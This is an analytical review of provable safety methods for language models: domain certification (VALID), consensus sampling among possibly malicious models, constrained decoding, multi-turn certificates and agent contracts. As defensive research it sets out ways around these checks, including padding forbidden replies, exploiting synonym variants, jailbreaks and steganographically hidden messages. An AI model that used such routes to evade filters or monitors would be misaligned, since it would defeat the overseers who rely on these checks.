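The proof has two cases. If y fails the test on prompt x, the system never returns it, so p(y|x) = 0. If y passes, rearranging the test gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · r(y). The system returns y in a given round only if it rejected all earlier draws, which has probability at most 1, and then draws y, which has probability L(y|x). Each round therefore adds at most 2^(kN) · r(y) to p(y|x), and there are at most T rounds, so p(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · r(y), a bound in which the prompt does not appear.

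The paper does not state the base of the logarithms in its algorithm, but the factor 2^(kN) requires base 2. (The results also use base 10, and one appendix lemma misprints the acceptance condition as L(y|x) ≤ k · r(y), without the exponential.) The base makes a large difference. In the medical experiment, the threshold that best separated on-topic from off-topic replies was k = 5.35. This multiplies the cap by 41 per token (3.7 nats) in base 2, but would multiply it by 211 with natural logarithms.

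An attack on VALID must get L to produce a forbidden reply without making that reply too likely. Emde and colleagues suppose that the reply "The cow drinks milk" is off topic. The prompt "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk" makes L very likely to produce the sentence, but this raises the log-ratio, so the test rejects the reply. "Which animal drinks milk?" may get the same sentence through, but only because L was unlikely to choose those exact words. Pasting in a text and asking for a copy defeats near access-freeness, but it fails against VALID when the guide gives the text a low enough probability.

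### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the first two, L was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and for the third it was Llama 3 with 8 billion. The guides had only 34, 109 and 184 million parameters. The off-topic text included film reviews and a Bible. For the medical test, it included answers from SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset, with its medical categories removed.

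When k was low enough for the test to reject 10% of on-topic replies, in every domain 95% of off-topic replies had a cap below 10^-10. At k = 5.35 in the medical domain, the test rejected 99% of off-topic replies and only 1% of on-topic ones. But a test that filters well can still give a weak certificate, because the cap grows with k. To cap every off-topic reply in the dataset at 10^-5 with a single draw, Emde and colleagues had to accept a false-rejection rate of 15%. Allowing five draws roughly halved false rejections at most thresholds and raised the cap only fivefold.

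They also measured the loss on PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. The model earned a point if it chose the right option and the test accepted the benchmark's written-out answer.

| Cap on each off-topic reply in the dataset | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| 10^-10 | 47.7% |

At 10^-10, the test therefore blocked about a third of the answers the model would otherwise have got right. Results were much weaker on medical questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The score was 37.1% even at a cap of 1, which rules nothing out, and 14.1% at 10^-10. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide's training on PubMedQA, whose text differs from exam questions. They suggest training the guide on questions like those in the exams, but have not tried it.

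The guide alone would be safer still, but much less capable. On an artificial sorting task, a small model trained only on the target domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### From one string to a forbidden region

Emde and colleagues informally describe domain certification as a bound on the probability "that the model provides an output outside its designated target domain". The formal definition is weaker because it caps the probability of each forbidden string separately. Suppose a forbidden recipe has 40 places where either of two words would do, which gives about 10^12 versions. If each version's probability is capped at 10^-10, the caps sum to about 110. Since this is more than 1, the system could meet every cap and still give some version of the recipe every time.

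The sum over F is intractable because F is enormous and hard to describe precisely. The paper uses the largest cap instead, which it estimates from a finite dataset of off-topic replies. The 10^-5 in the medical experiment is therefore a proven limit for each reply in that dataset. Anyone can compute the cap for another string, but it may be higher.

The length-normalised threshold makes the sum particularly hard to control. Let F_N be the set of forbidden replies with N tokens. Adding up the theorem's caps gives

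p(F|x) ≤ T · Σ 2^(kN) · r(F_N), summed over all lengths N.

At k = 5.35 and N = 100, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10^161. The bound is vacuous unless the guide produces forbidden replies of that length with probability below 10^-161. Any one such string may well be that improbable, but the whole set is much more probable, because the number of strings also grows exponentially with length.

An artificial example shows that the system can actually fail, so the trouble is more than a loose inequality. Suppose there are 32 equally suitable tokens at each position of a 100-token forbidden reply, and the guide gives each of them probability 2^-10, or about 0.001. On some jailbreak prompt, L chooses evenly among all 2^500 versions. Each version then has probability 2^-500 under L and 2^-1000 under the guide, a log-ratio of 500 bits. The threshold is 535 bits, so every version passes. The system therefore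 gives a forbidden reply every time, even though each version has a probability below 10^-150, which is within the theorem's cap of about 10^-140.

An attacker could also exploit the averaging by asking the model to pad its reply. The test would reject a 100-token recipe with a log-ratio of 10 bits per token on its own. But if the reply also contains 900 tokens of ordinary medical text at 1 bit per token, the average falls to 1.9 bits and the whole reply passes. VALID may still be a useful filter, since it rejected 99% of off-topic replies in the medical experiment, but those were replies to ordinary questions, not attacks designed to get past the test.

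*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the opposite tradeoff by bounding the probability of any harmful output, but only for a given prompt. Well-trained models rarely produce harmful outputs, so ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero. The method therefore steers generation towards harm to find a tighter lower bound that is still rigorous. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different prompt from the one tested.

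### A fixed threshold

Replacing kN with a constant K gives a true bound on the region. VALID then becomes CP-k with at most T draws and a reference that never sees the prompt. Its ratio bound is K ln 2 + ln T for every reply, whatever the length, so the event bound gives

p(F|x) ≤ 2^K · T · r(F).

If K = 10, T = 1 and the guide produces something forbidden once in a billion samples, no prompt can raise the probability of a forbidden reply above about one in a million. This bound holds however many ways there are to word the reply, because r(F) already includes them all.

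However, a fixed threshold rejects long answers, even good ones. Emde and colleagues give an example in which L assigns each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide assigns 0.05 to on-topic tokens and 0.01 to off-topic ones. Each token then adds 1 bit to the log-ratio in an on-topic reply and 3.3 bits in an off-topic one. With K = 10, the test rejects every on-topic reply longer than ten tokens. Raising K to 100 allows on-topic replies of up to 100 tokens, but also off-topic replies of up to 30. At K = 100, the region bound multiplies r(F) by 2^100, or about 10^30, so it is vacuous unless r(F) is below 10^-30, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

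A better guide would reduce the number of bits needed per token, but some would still be needed because the guide doesn't know the question. Suppose a service always gives the one correct answer to each of a million questions, and all the answers are different. The guide's probabilities for these answers sum to at most 1, so at least one answer has a probability of a millionth or less. Accepting that answer requires K to be at least 20 bits, which multiplies the reference risk by a million. The guarantee therefore has to be weaker when good replies depend more on the question.

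### What the guide misses

Without the prompt, the guide also cannot be used to check whether a reply suits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." The guide gives this reply the same probability whether the user asked how often a tax report is due, for which it is a good answer, or how often to shower, for which it is a bad one. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question, so that the second reply would mention showering. This would help the guide identify off-topic replies, but it would also make replies longer.

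A small guide also captures little meaning. It may give similar probabilities to "take this drug with alcohol" and "do not take this drug with alcohol", since both are ordinary medical sentences. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID can probably keep a model on topic but not align it. This limits its use against dangerous knowledge close to the permitted subject. A guide for a chemistry tutor has to learn the language of chemical synthesis, which raises the probability it gives to a nerve agent recipe. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow domain to train a guide on.

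An attacker might also ask L to begin its reply with a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability, and then to explain how to build a bomb. Emde and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the attacker learns only whether a reply passed, not the guide's probabilities. The theorem still holds for the combined reply, but its cap rises with r(y).

Running VALID takes up to T draws from the large model L, plus an evaluation by the guide for each draw. The guides in the experiments were small enough to add little computation, and training the medical guide took about two hours on eight H100 processors. Extra draws help only if L's replies vary. With sampling turned off, L produces the same reply every time, so a prompt that fails on the first draw will fail on all T.

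## The case for agreement among several models

Near access-freeness, best-of-n sampling and VALID all need a reference whose risk someone has established beforehand. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) argues that establishing this risk may be impossible for some harms. A model can hide a message in ordinary text or in a picture (steganography) so well that no efficient test can find it, and no general procedure can detect every vulnerability planted in a piece of code. Inspecting a single model's outputs therefore cannot rule out either harm.

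Kalai and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, that some number of the models are safe, without anyone having to know which. Cryptographers make a similar assumption when they design protocols for an "honest majority" of participants. Choosing the most impressive model would not guarantee safety, because it could be the malicious one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a random number generator that NIST standardised. It looked like the best design available but later turned out to contain a backdoor from the US National Security Agency.

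If two models independently write the same reply, it hardly matters that one of them may be malicious, because the other wrote it too. Two long replies almost never match word for word, but software can compute how likely the second model was to write the first model's reply.

### Consensus sampling

Let r₁, …, r_k be the distributions of k models over replies to one prompt. The deployer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm then works as follows:

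1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a reply y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y, and sort these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise discard y and start again. After R rejections, abstain.

A reply almost always passes if all the models give it similar probabilities, and almost never passes if only one model would write it. With two models and s = 1, the numerator is the smaller of two probabilities, so the replies that pass follow the same distribution as under CP-Δ. The proof assumes that the software sees each model's true probabilities, so the guarantee would not cover a model that could misreport them.

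### A ratio bound of ln R

Write g(y) for the average of the s lowest probabilities of y, and p for the distribution of the whole system.

1. In any one round, the software draws y with probability equal to the average over all k models, then accepts it with probability g(y) divided by that average. The product is g(y).
2. The system reaches each round with probability at most 1, and there are R rounds, so p(y) ≤ R · g(y).
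3. Take any set S of s models, and let r_S be their average distribution. The average of the s lowest probabilities cannot exceed the average over S, so g(y) ≤ r_S(y).
4. Therefore p(y) ≤ R · r_S(y) for every reply y, and p(F) ≤ R · r_S(F) for every forbidden set F.

Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. In the terms used so far, it is a ratio bound of ln R with δ = 0, with the average of s models as the reference. Step 3 holds for every choice of S, so it holds for the s safest models even though nobody knows which they are. The other k − s models can have any distributions and even coordinate.

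The factor R still multiplies the reference risk. In a talk on the work, also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) gave the example of models that attackers can jailbreak perhaps 5% of the time, where the guarantee is weak if the factor is 10. The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never produce by accident, such as a hidden message or a deliberate backdoor.

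### A three-model example

Suppose there are three models and three possible replies, A, B and F, of which only F is forbidden. Models 1 and 2 are safe, in that each gives F a probability of 1%. Model 3 always answers F. The deployer sets s = 2.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 60% |
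| B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.327 | 60% |
| F | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 3% |

Picking a model at random would produce F 34% of the time. Under consensus sampling, one round returns A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.195 and F with probability 0.01. These add up to 0.405, so a round fails with probability 0.595. With R = 5, the system abstains 7.5% of the time (0.595⁵) and returns F 2.3% of the time, within the bound of 5 × 1% = 5%.

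With s = 1, every reply that a user receives in this example is forbidden, even though the setting looks more cautious. Model 3 never answers A or B, so the lowest probability of each is zero and the system can return only F. It does so with probability 4.9% over five rounds and otherwise abstains, so the 5% bound still holds. R-robustness limits how often a request leads to a forbidden reply, but not the share of forbidden replies among those the system returns, which can be large when the system rarely answers.

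### Overlap and abstention

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all replies, which is 0.405 in the example with s = 2. Each round returns a reply with probability Z, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R.

A hostile model can lower Z by giving good replies a probability of zero, but if most of the models are safe, it can only do so much. Define the overlap of a set S of models as

Δ(S) = Σ min over i in S of r_i(y), summed over all replies y.

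The overlap is 1 if the models in S are identical and 0 if no reply is possible under all of them. For two models, it equals 1 − TV. If two of three models are safe, the second-lowest probability of any reply is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the two lowest probabilities is therefore at least half the lower safe probability, so Z ≥ Δ(S)/2. More generally, Z ≥ Δ(S)/s whenever more than half the models are safe.

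If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing an abstention probability below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the reference risk, or 3.8 nats. If there are k − s unsafe models, only k − s + 1 of the safe ones need to overlap. For example, with eight safe models and two unsafe ones, an overlap among any three of the eight is enough.

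Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves a better tradeoff. Any rule that always answers must give some reply a probability at least 1/Z times the average probability that some set of s models gives it. Abstaining part of the time lowers this factor in proportion.

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues argue that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and propose a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, the variant returns one of the rejected replies, chosen by a score based on the higher probabilities that the models gave each reply. In simulations with artificial hostile models, consensus sampling abstained 76% of the time and returned a safe model's reply 13% of the time, while the variant returned a safe model's reply 77% of the time. The variant therefore returned a hostile model's reply on about 23% of requests,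 roughly twice as often as consensus sampling did. The variant's guarantee also includes an extra term of up to (1 − Z)^R, which Cui and colleagues treat as negligible. That is reasonable when Z is 0.4, but the term can reach about 0.9 when Z is 0.001 and R is 100.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes an earlier method, in which an agent learns by imitating a demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator for help when its models disagree. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. Events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge then have a bounded probability under the agent, and its requests for help quickly become rarer.

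### Hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues also bound how much an unsafe model can communicate through the system. They show that consensus sampling has exactly the same output distribution as drawing R replies from the average of the safe models, then letting the unsafe models influence only which of the R to return, or whether to abstain. This is best-of-R sampling with a malicious judge, which explains why the ratio bound is ln R for both methods.

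The judge has R + 1 options, so a single choice conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the safe models' replies already contain. With R = 4, this is 2.3 bits. A credit card number of 20 digits takes 67 bits, and the probability that a safe model's reply happens to encode a particular one is presumably around 2^-67. The system is at most four times as likely as a safe model to produce such a reply. Both limits apply to one reply to one prompt, and leakage can build up over repeated calls.

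### Two small experiments

The first experiment used strings of 64 bits in place of text. One safe source chose every bit by a fair coin flip, and the other gave each bit a 52% chance of being 1. A third source also used fair coin flips, except at 1 to 16 secretly chosen positions, which it fixed to spell out a message. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5. A one-bit message appears in half of all random strings anyway, so consensus sampling did little to suppress it. It suppressed messages more strongly as they grew longer and rarer under the safe sources. Raising R made it abstain less often.

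The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images, though they looked normal. The table gives the results for s = 2, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

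| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Source picked at random | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

With only 30 prompts, a true failure rate of 10% would be compatible with these results. The adversary was also deliberately simple. For each prompt it gave probability 1 to its own image and zero to everything else, which makes it easy to reject. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Z is then almost exactly 1/2, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for the four values of R, which fits the table. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms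 that the algorithm works as the theory predicts on real image probabilities, but it does not show how much two separately built models overlap.

### Long replies

Overlap may be tiny for long free-form text, even between harmless models. Suppose a reply has 50 places where either of two synonyms would do. One model picks the first synonym 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, independently at each place. Their overlap is about 2.6 in a million. If the third model is hostile and gives these replies a probability of zero, the system needs about 540,000 rounds to answer half of its requests, and the bound multiplies the reference risk by the same number.

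Kalai and colleagues reply that good language models are more consistent than this. A model that has used one punctuation style for half a page will probably keep using it, whichever style it uses most often in general. If the first choice of synonym determined the other 49, the overlap in the example would remain at 0.4. They also point to short or tightly constrained outputs, such as yes/no decisions, chemical formulas and identifying a fact, where models can differ in far fewer ways.

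An independent test supports the distinction. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tuned four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice and three on sound advice. They also trained all four to classify users' requests in a fixed format. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, consensus sampling returned 326 of 360 classifications but only 2 of 80 free-form medical answers. With s = 3, it returned all 360 classifications and 78 of the medical answers, one of which was harmful.

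The improvement is this large because, with s = 1, any one model can block a reply by giving it a low probability, whereas with s = 3, a reply that two models agree on is accepted fairly often. But the deployer then has to be right that three of the four models are safe. The three sound models also shared the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so separately developed models would probably overlap less.

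Narang and colleagues prefer to check for agreement at every token. One of their rules applies CP-Δ's minimum and rescaling to each token. This avoids throwing away a whole reply over one disputed word, and every request got an answer. But each rescaling can raise the probabilities, and these increases multiply over the length of the reply, so the rule has no fixed bound like R.

### Shared weaknesses

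The theorem requires only that s of the models are safe on the given prompt. The models need not fail independently, but independence would make this condition plausible. If each of three models is unsafe on 1% of prompts, independently of the others, two or more are unsafe on about 0.03% of prompts. If they all fail on the same prompts, the figure is 1%, and the second and third models add no protection.

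Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates drawn from different models were worth fewer than two independent ones.

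These results are about wrong answers, so they bear only indirectly on safety. They are most worrying for jailbreaks, since models trained on similar text may well be vulnerable to the same one. Two developers are much less likely to plant the same secret message by coincidence. Narang and colleagues directly tested the effect of having several harmful models, using a rule that requires three of the four models to support each token. With one, two and three models trained on harmful advice, 1, 13 and 36 out of 80 answers were harmful, respectively.

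Kalai and colleagues recommend training the models in different ways, or in different organisations, to make shared failures less likely. But this also tends to reduce the models' overlap, which may lead to more abstentions.

### Designing for overlap

Kalai and colleagues propose creating the overlap by steering all the models towards one "canonical" distribution for each prompt. They suggest basing this distribution on a small model that is too weak to hide messages or vulnerabilities. Large models could give the small model short hints and then check its answer, or developers could train the large models to stay close to it. For a mathematical question, the canonical distribution could be the small model's output restricted to valid proofs, which the small model would rarely find without help. They have not tested any of these designs and leave most of the work to future research.

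A cruder option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it raises the bound from R to 2^L · R and allows another L bits of leakage. Kalai and colleagues defend the looser bound by analogy with differential privacy, where systems often seem to protect privacy in practice even when ε is too large for the worst-case theory to guarantee it. An adversary that cannot see the safe models' distributions may be unable to exploit all the leakage the bound allows. With L = 20, though, the proven bound is about a million times weaker, and any protection beyond it depends on that assumption about the adversary.

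## The case for limiting violations directly, without a reference model

Every method so far compares the deployed model with one or more other models. But what matters to a deployer is how often the model produces something forbidden, and a comparison is only a means of limiting that. A more direct approach is to specify the forbidden region F and require

p(F|x) ≤ δ for every prompt x.

This is the event bound without the term e^ε · r(F|x). In privacy terms, it keeps δ and discards ε.

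Limiting only the forbidden outputs, F, has the main advantage of leaving all other outputs unrestricted, whereas a ratio bound also limits how often the model can give correct answers. The model can be far better at chemistry than any older model, as long as it almost never writes the forbidden recipes. This approach also needs no trusted reference model. However, someone has to specify what F contains, and the guarantee no longer covers harms that nobody thought to describe.

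### Hard exclusion

The strictest version sets δ to zero. In constrained decoding, a program works out before each token is drawn which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It gives every other token probability zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If a bank allows a model to answer only "approve", "reject" or "refer to a manager", no prompt can make it write anything else.

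The rescaling can have unwanted effects if the permitted set is badly chosen. Suppose the bank leaves "refer to a manager" out of the permitted set, and on a confusing application the model gives that answer a probability of 99.8% and the other two 0.1% each. After rescaling, the model approves half of such applications.

Fixed permissions do the same for an agent's actions. For example, payment software can block every transfer above $100. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the check has to come before the action. Software that inspects only the result of an action can hide that result from the agent, but it cannot undo a payment. The system must also block the action if the check itself crashes, or the probability of a violation will no longer be zero.

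Programs can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. In Agent-C, rules are written in formal logic, and a solver enforces them as the agent generates actions. It achieved perfect compliance on simulated retail and airline tasks. AgentSpec, which checks rules while the agent runs, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

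All of this depends on whether a program can recognise the forbidden region exactly. A program can check an amount, a recipient or a file path, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph would help someone make a nerve agent. A ban on certain chemical names would block textbooks and miss a recipe written in code words.

### Required and permitted behaviour

A system that refuses every request satisfies any limit on F. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore sets a lower bound on behaviour as well as an upper one:

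L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

Each L is a set of possible histories of the system. L_min contains the histories the system must be able to produce, L_system those it can produce, and L_max those it is permitted to produce. A bank might include in L_min a history in which a sound application is approved, and exclude from L_max any history in which a payment is made without an approval. A system that always refuses then fails the first inclusion, L_min ⊆ L_system, because it can never approve anything.

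The lower bound is weak because it requires only that each history in L_min be possible. A system that approves one sound application in a million would satisfy it. Gopinath notes that guarantees of response or eventual completion need further conditions. A deployer who wants a useful assistant would therefore have to set a minimum success rate alongside δ.

### Certificates for a whole conversation

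When no program can recognise F exactly, δ must be above zero, and the small risks of each turn add up. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to bound the risk of a whole conversation. They represent the conversation so far as a point in a space, its state, and count part of that space as safe. At each turn, an attacker sees the state and chooses a message within a fixed number of character edits of some reference message. The k-turn certified robustness, ρ_k, is the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the conversation stays safe for k turns. The failure allowance for the transcript is 1 − ρ_k.

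If every turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever the state and the message, then all k turns of a conversation stay safe with probability ρ_k ≥ p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is 60% for 10 turns and 8% for 50. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on it in general, because the probability is exactly p^k when turns are independent and each is safe with probability p. A better bound requires more information about how conversations behave.

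Their first proposal is to group similar states into clusters, which they call modes. The intra-mode safety is the lowest probability that a turn stays both safe and in the same mode. The transition safety is the lowest probability that a turn which changes mode is safe. The theorem says that ρ_k is at least the product of the relevant figures over all k turns, for the worst possible sequence of modes. (If the modes overlap, so that one state can belong to κ of them, the bound is divided by κ.)

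Liu and colleagues give an example with 20 turns, a worst-case safety of 0.9 per turn, an intra-mode safety of 0.98 and a transition safety of 0.7. If the conversation changes mode at most three times, the two bounds are:

- multiplying the worst case: 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12
- using modes: 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 0.71 × 0.34 ≈ 0.24

The second bound is twice as high, but its transition safety of 0.7 does not fit the definitions. The 0.9 is the minimum over all turns, including those that change mode, so the transition safety cannot be below 0.9. Replacing 0.7 with 0.9 raises the bound to 0.52. A more serious problem is that an attacker has no reason to stop at three mode changes. If the attacker can change mode on every turn, the bound falls back to 0.9^20.

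The second proposal is safety persistence. A system is (α, β)-persistent if, from any safe state and under any allowed attack, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its distance from the unsafe region. Then ρ_k, the probability of staying safe for k turns, is at least β^k and at least 1 − k(1 − β). With β = 0.98, the second bound guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe for five turns. Liu and colleagues say that β^k improves on p^k when β is greater than p. By their definitions, β cannot be greater than p, because staying safe and keeping the distance is never more likely than staying safe.

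The tests used 150 harmful requests on six models, all now well behind the best. The attacker could change up to five characters per message. The tests also included a version of Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads up to the harmful one. The table gives some of the results for that attack.

| Model | Turns | Bound from p^k | Certified bound | Conversations that stayed safe |
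|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

GPT-4o had the highest bounds of the six models, and even its five-turn certificate allows 45% of conversations to become unsafe. The observed rates were always above the bounds, but bounds this low are easy to exceed, and the attack followed fixed templates instead of adapting to the model's replies. The certified figures also contain a discrepancy. They come from a formula that combines modes with persistence, and by the paper's derivation the combined bound can never exceed the bound from modes alone. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, the paper reports 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone.

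### Contracts between components

An agent can go wrong in more places than a chatbot, and different checks become possible at different times. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that visits residents of a care home. Before it moves, software can check its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. After that, only the robot's sensors can reveal that a room is closed for a clinical procedure, and nothing can detect a resident stepping into its path until it is moving. Bensalem and colleagues therefore argue that a safe agent needs at least three separate layers of checks.

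Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with some probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. Then

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however the failures are related. If each probability is 0.99, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. There is also an exact formula, which multiplies p₁ by the probability that the second guarantee holds given the first, and then by the probability that the third holds given both. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, these conditional probabilities might be 0.995 and 0.998, which gives 98.3%.

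Another formula in the paper, which adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together, is not a valid lower bound. If all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail separately, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, but the system is safe only 90% of the time.

Bensalem and colleagues present no experiment in their position paper, and they call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". The required probabilities are difficult to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. The estimates have to be redone whenever the developer replaces the model.

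### Behavioural contracts without independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues supply measurements for a similar kind of contract. Their behavioural contract lists conditions for starting a session, hard constraints, soft constraints and a way to recover from soft violations. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies it if two things hold:

1. With probability at least p, the agent never breaks a hard constraint during the session.
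2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps.

The δ in this definition is a tolerated shortfall in soft compliance. The counterpart of the failure allowance is 1 − p.

An earlier version of the framework combined agents by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that, once the handover between two agents has gone well, the second agent's success does not depend on the first's. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 two-agent missions on retail and financial tasks, scored by ordinary code. In a third of the missions, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent failed in 39.4% of these missions and the second in 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%. In 90% of the missions where at least one agent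 failed, both did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but choosing one from another company did not consistently weaken it further.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how the agents are arranged. If both have to succeed, multiplying predicts a success rate of 38%, while the actual rate was 60%, so the prediction is too cautious. If one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes, multiplying predicts that both will fail on 15% of missions, while the measured rate was 36%.

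Without any assumption about how failures are related, the lower bound is often useless. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same mission, because their failures could be spread so that every mission has one. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possibilities with data:

1. They measure how often each agent succeeds, and how often each pair or trio of agents succeeds together.
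2. They put a confidence interval around each of these rates.
3. A linear program searches every joint distribution of successes and failures that fits the intervals, and finds the one in which all the agents succeed least often.

The theorem guarantees that the true success rate is at least this minimum, with at least the chosen confidence, here 95%. It assumes that missions are independent draws from one distribution, but nothing about how the agents' failures are related. In a test of four agents on 717 missions, all four succeeded in 53.3%. The certified minimum was 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding trios. A deployer who has run the whole system can skip the linear program and compute a confidence interval for the success rate directly, which here gives a minimum of about 50%.

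Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against filling the gaps with a fitted statistical model instead. They simulated three agents whose failures fit such a model for every pair but not for all three together. A lower bound that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of runs with 250 missions and 1% of runs with 2,000, because more data reduced the estimate's uncertainty without correcting its error.

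### Tail-risk budgets

Contracts of this kind count every hard violation equally, although some are far worse than others. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give each step of an agent's work a cost and limit the total. Most steps cost almost nothing and a few could be disastrous, so an average would hide the danger. They look at the worst 5% of possible outcomes instead. The agent starts with a budget of 20, and before each step the software does the following:

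1. It draws 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and estimates the cost of each.
2. It averages the highest 5% or so of these costs, with slightly more weight on the highest.
3. If the result is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and its cost comes off the budget. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead but the work then stops.
4. If the result is above the remaining budget, the software rejects the step and tries another action. After three failed retries, it returns a fixed safe reply and stops.

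The costs combine fixed rules with a risk score from a language model. Under the rules alone, reading a file has a cost of 0.4, and emailing an address outside the company has a cost of at least 38.9.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, with four models. Attacks placed directly in the user's request succeeded 76.89% of the time without a defence and 45.15% with the budget. For attacks hidden in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 48.60% to 29.73%. Performance on ordinary tasks did not suffer, but the method needed 2.34 times as much computation. Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the shared budget. Without it, direct attacks on Llama 3 70B succeeded 87.75% of the time, as often as with no defence, compared with 43.50% for the full method.

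This reduction is useful, but nobody has proved a bound for it. The budget is in units of the scorer's estimates, so staying within a budget of 20 does not imply any particular probability of a forbidden action.

### Outside the tested conditions

With the exception of hard exclusion, none of these schemes bounds p(F|x) itself. They bound how often a checker reports a violation, or how often violations occur in conditions like those of the tests. If a checker flags some outputs as forbidden, then

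p(F|x) ≤ p(flagged|x) + p(forbidden but not flagged|x).

An attacker will try to raise the second term. The default checker that Liu and colleagues use looks for refusals and for phrases such as "how to make" and "bomb", so it would count a recipe written in code words as safe. Their certificate also covers only small edits to a reference message, and an attacker can write an entirely different one. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their certificate holds only for the tested mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents. A deployer can learn little from success on randomly drawn missions about missions that an attacker designs.

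Pan and colleagues tested their method with a faulty scorer by altering 10% of the scores at random. The success rate of direct attacks rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%. But an attacker would look for errors on the most harmful steps, where random errors seldom fall.

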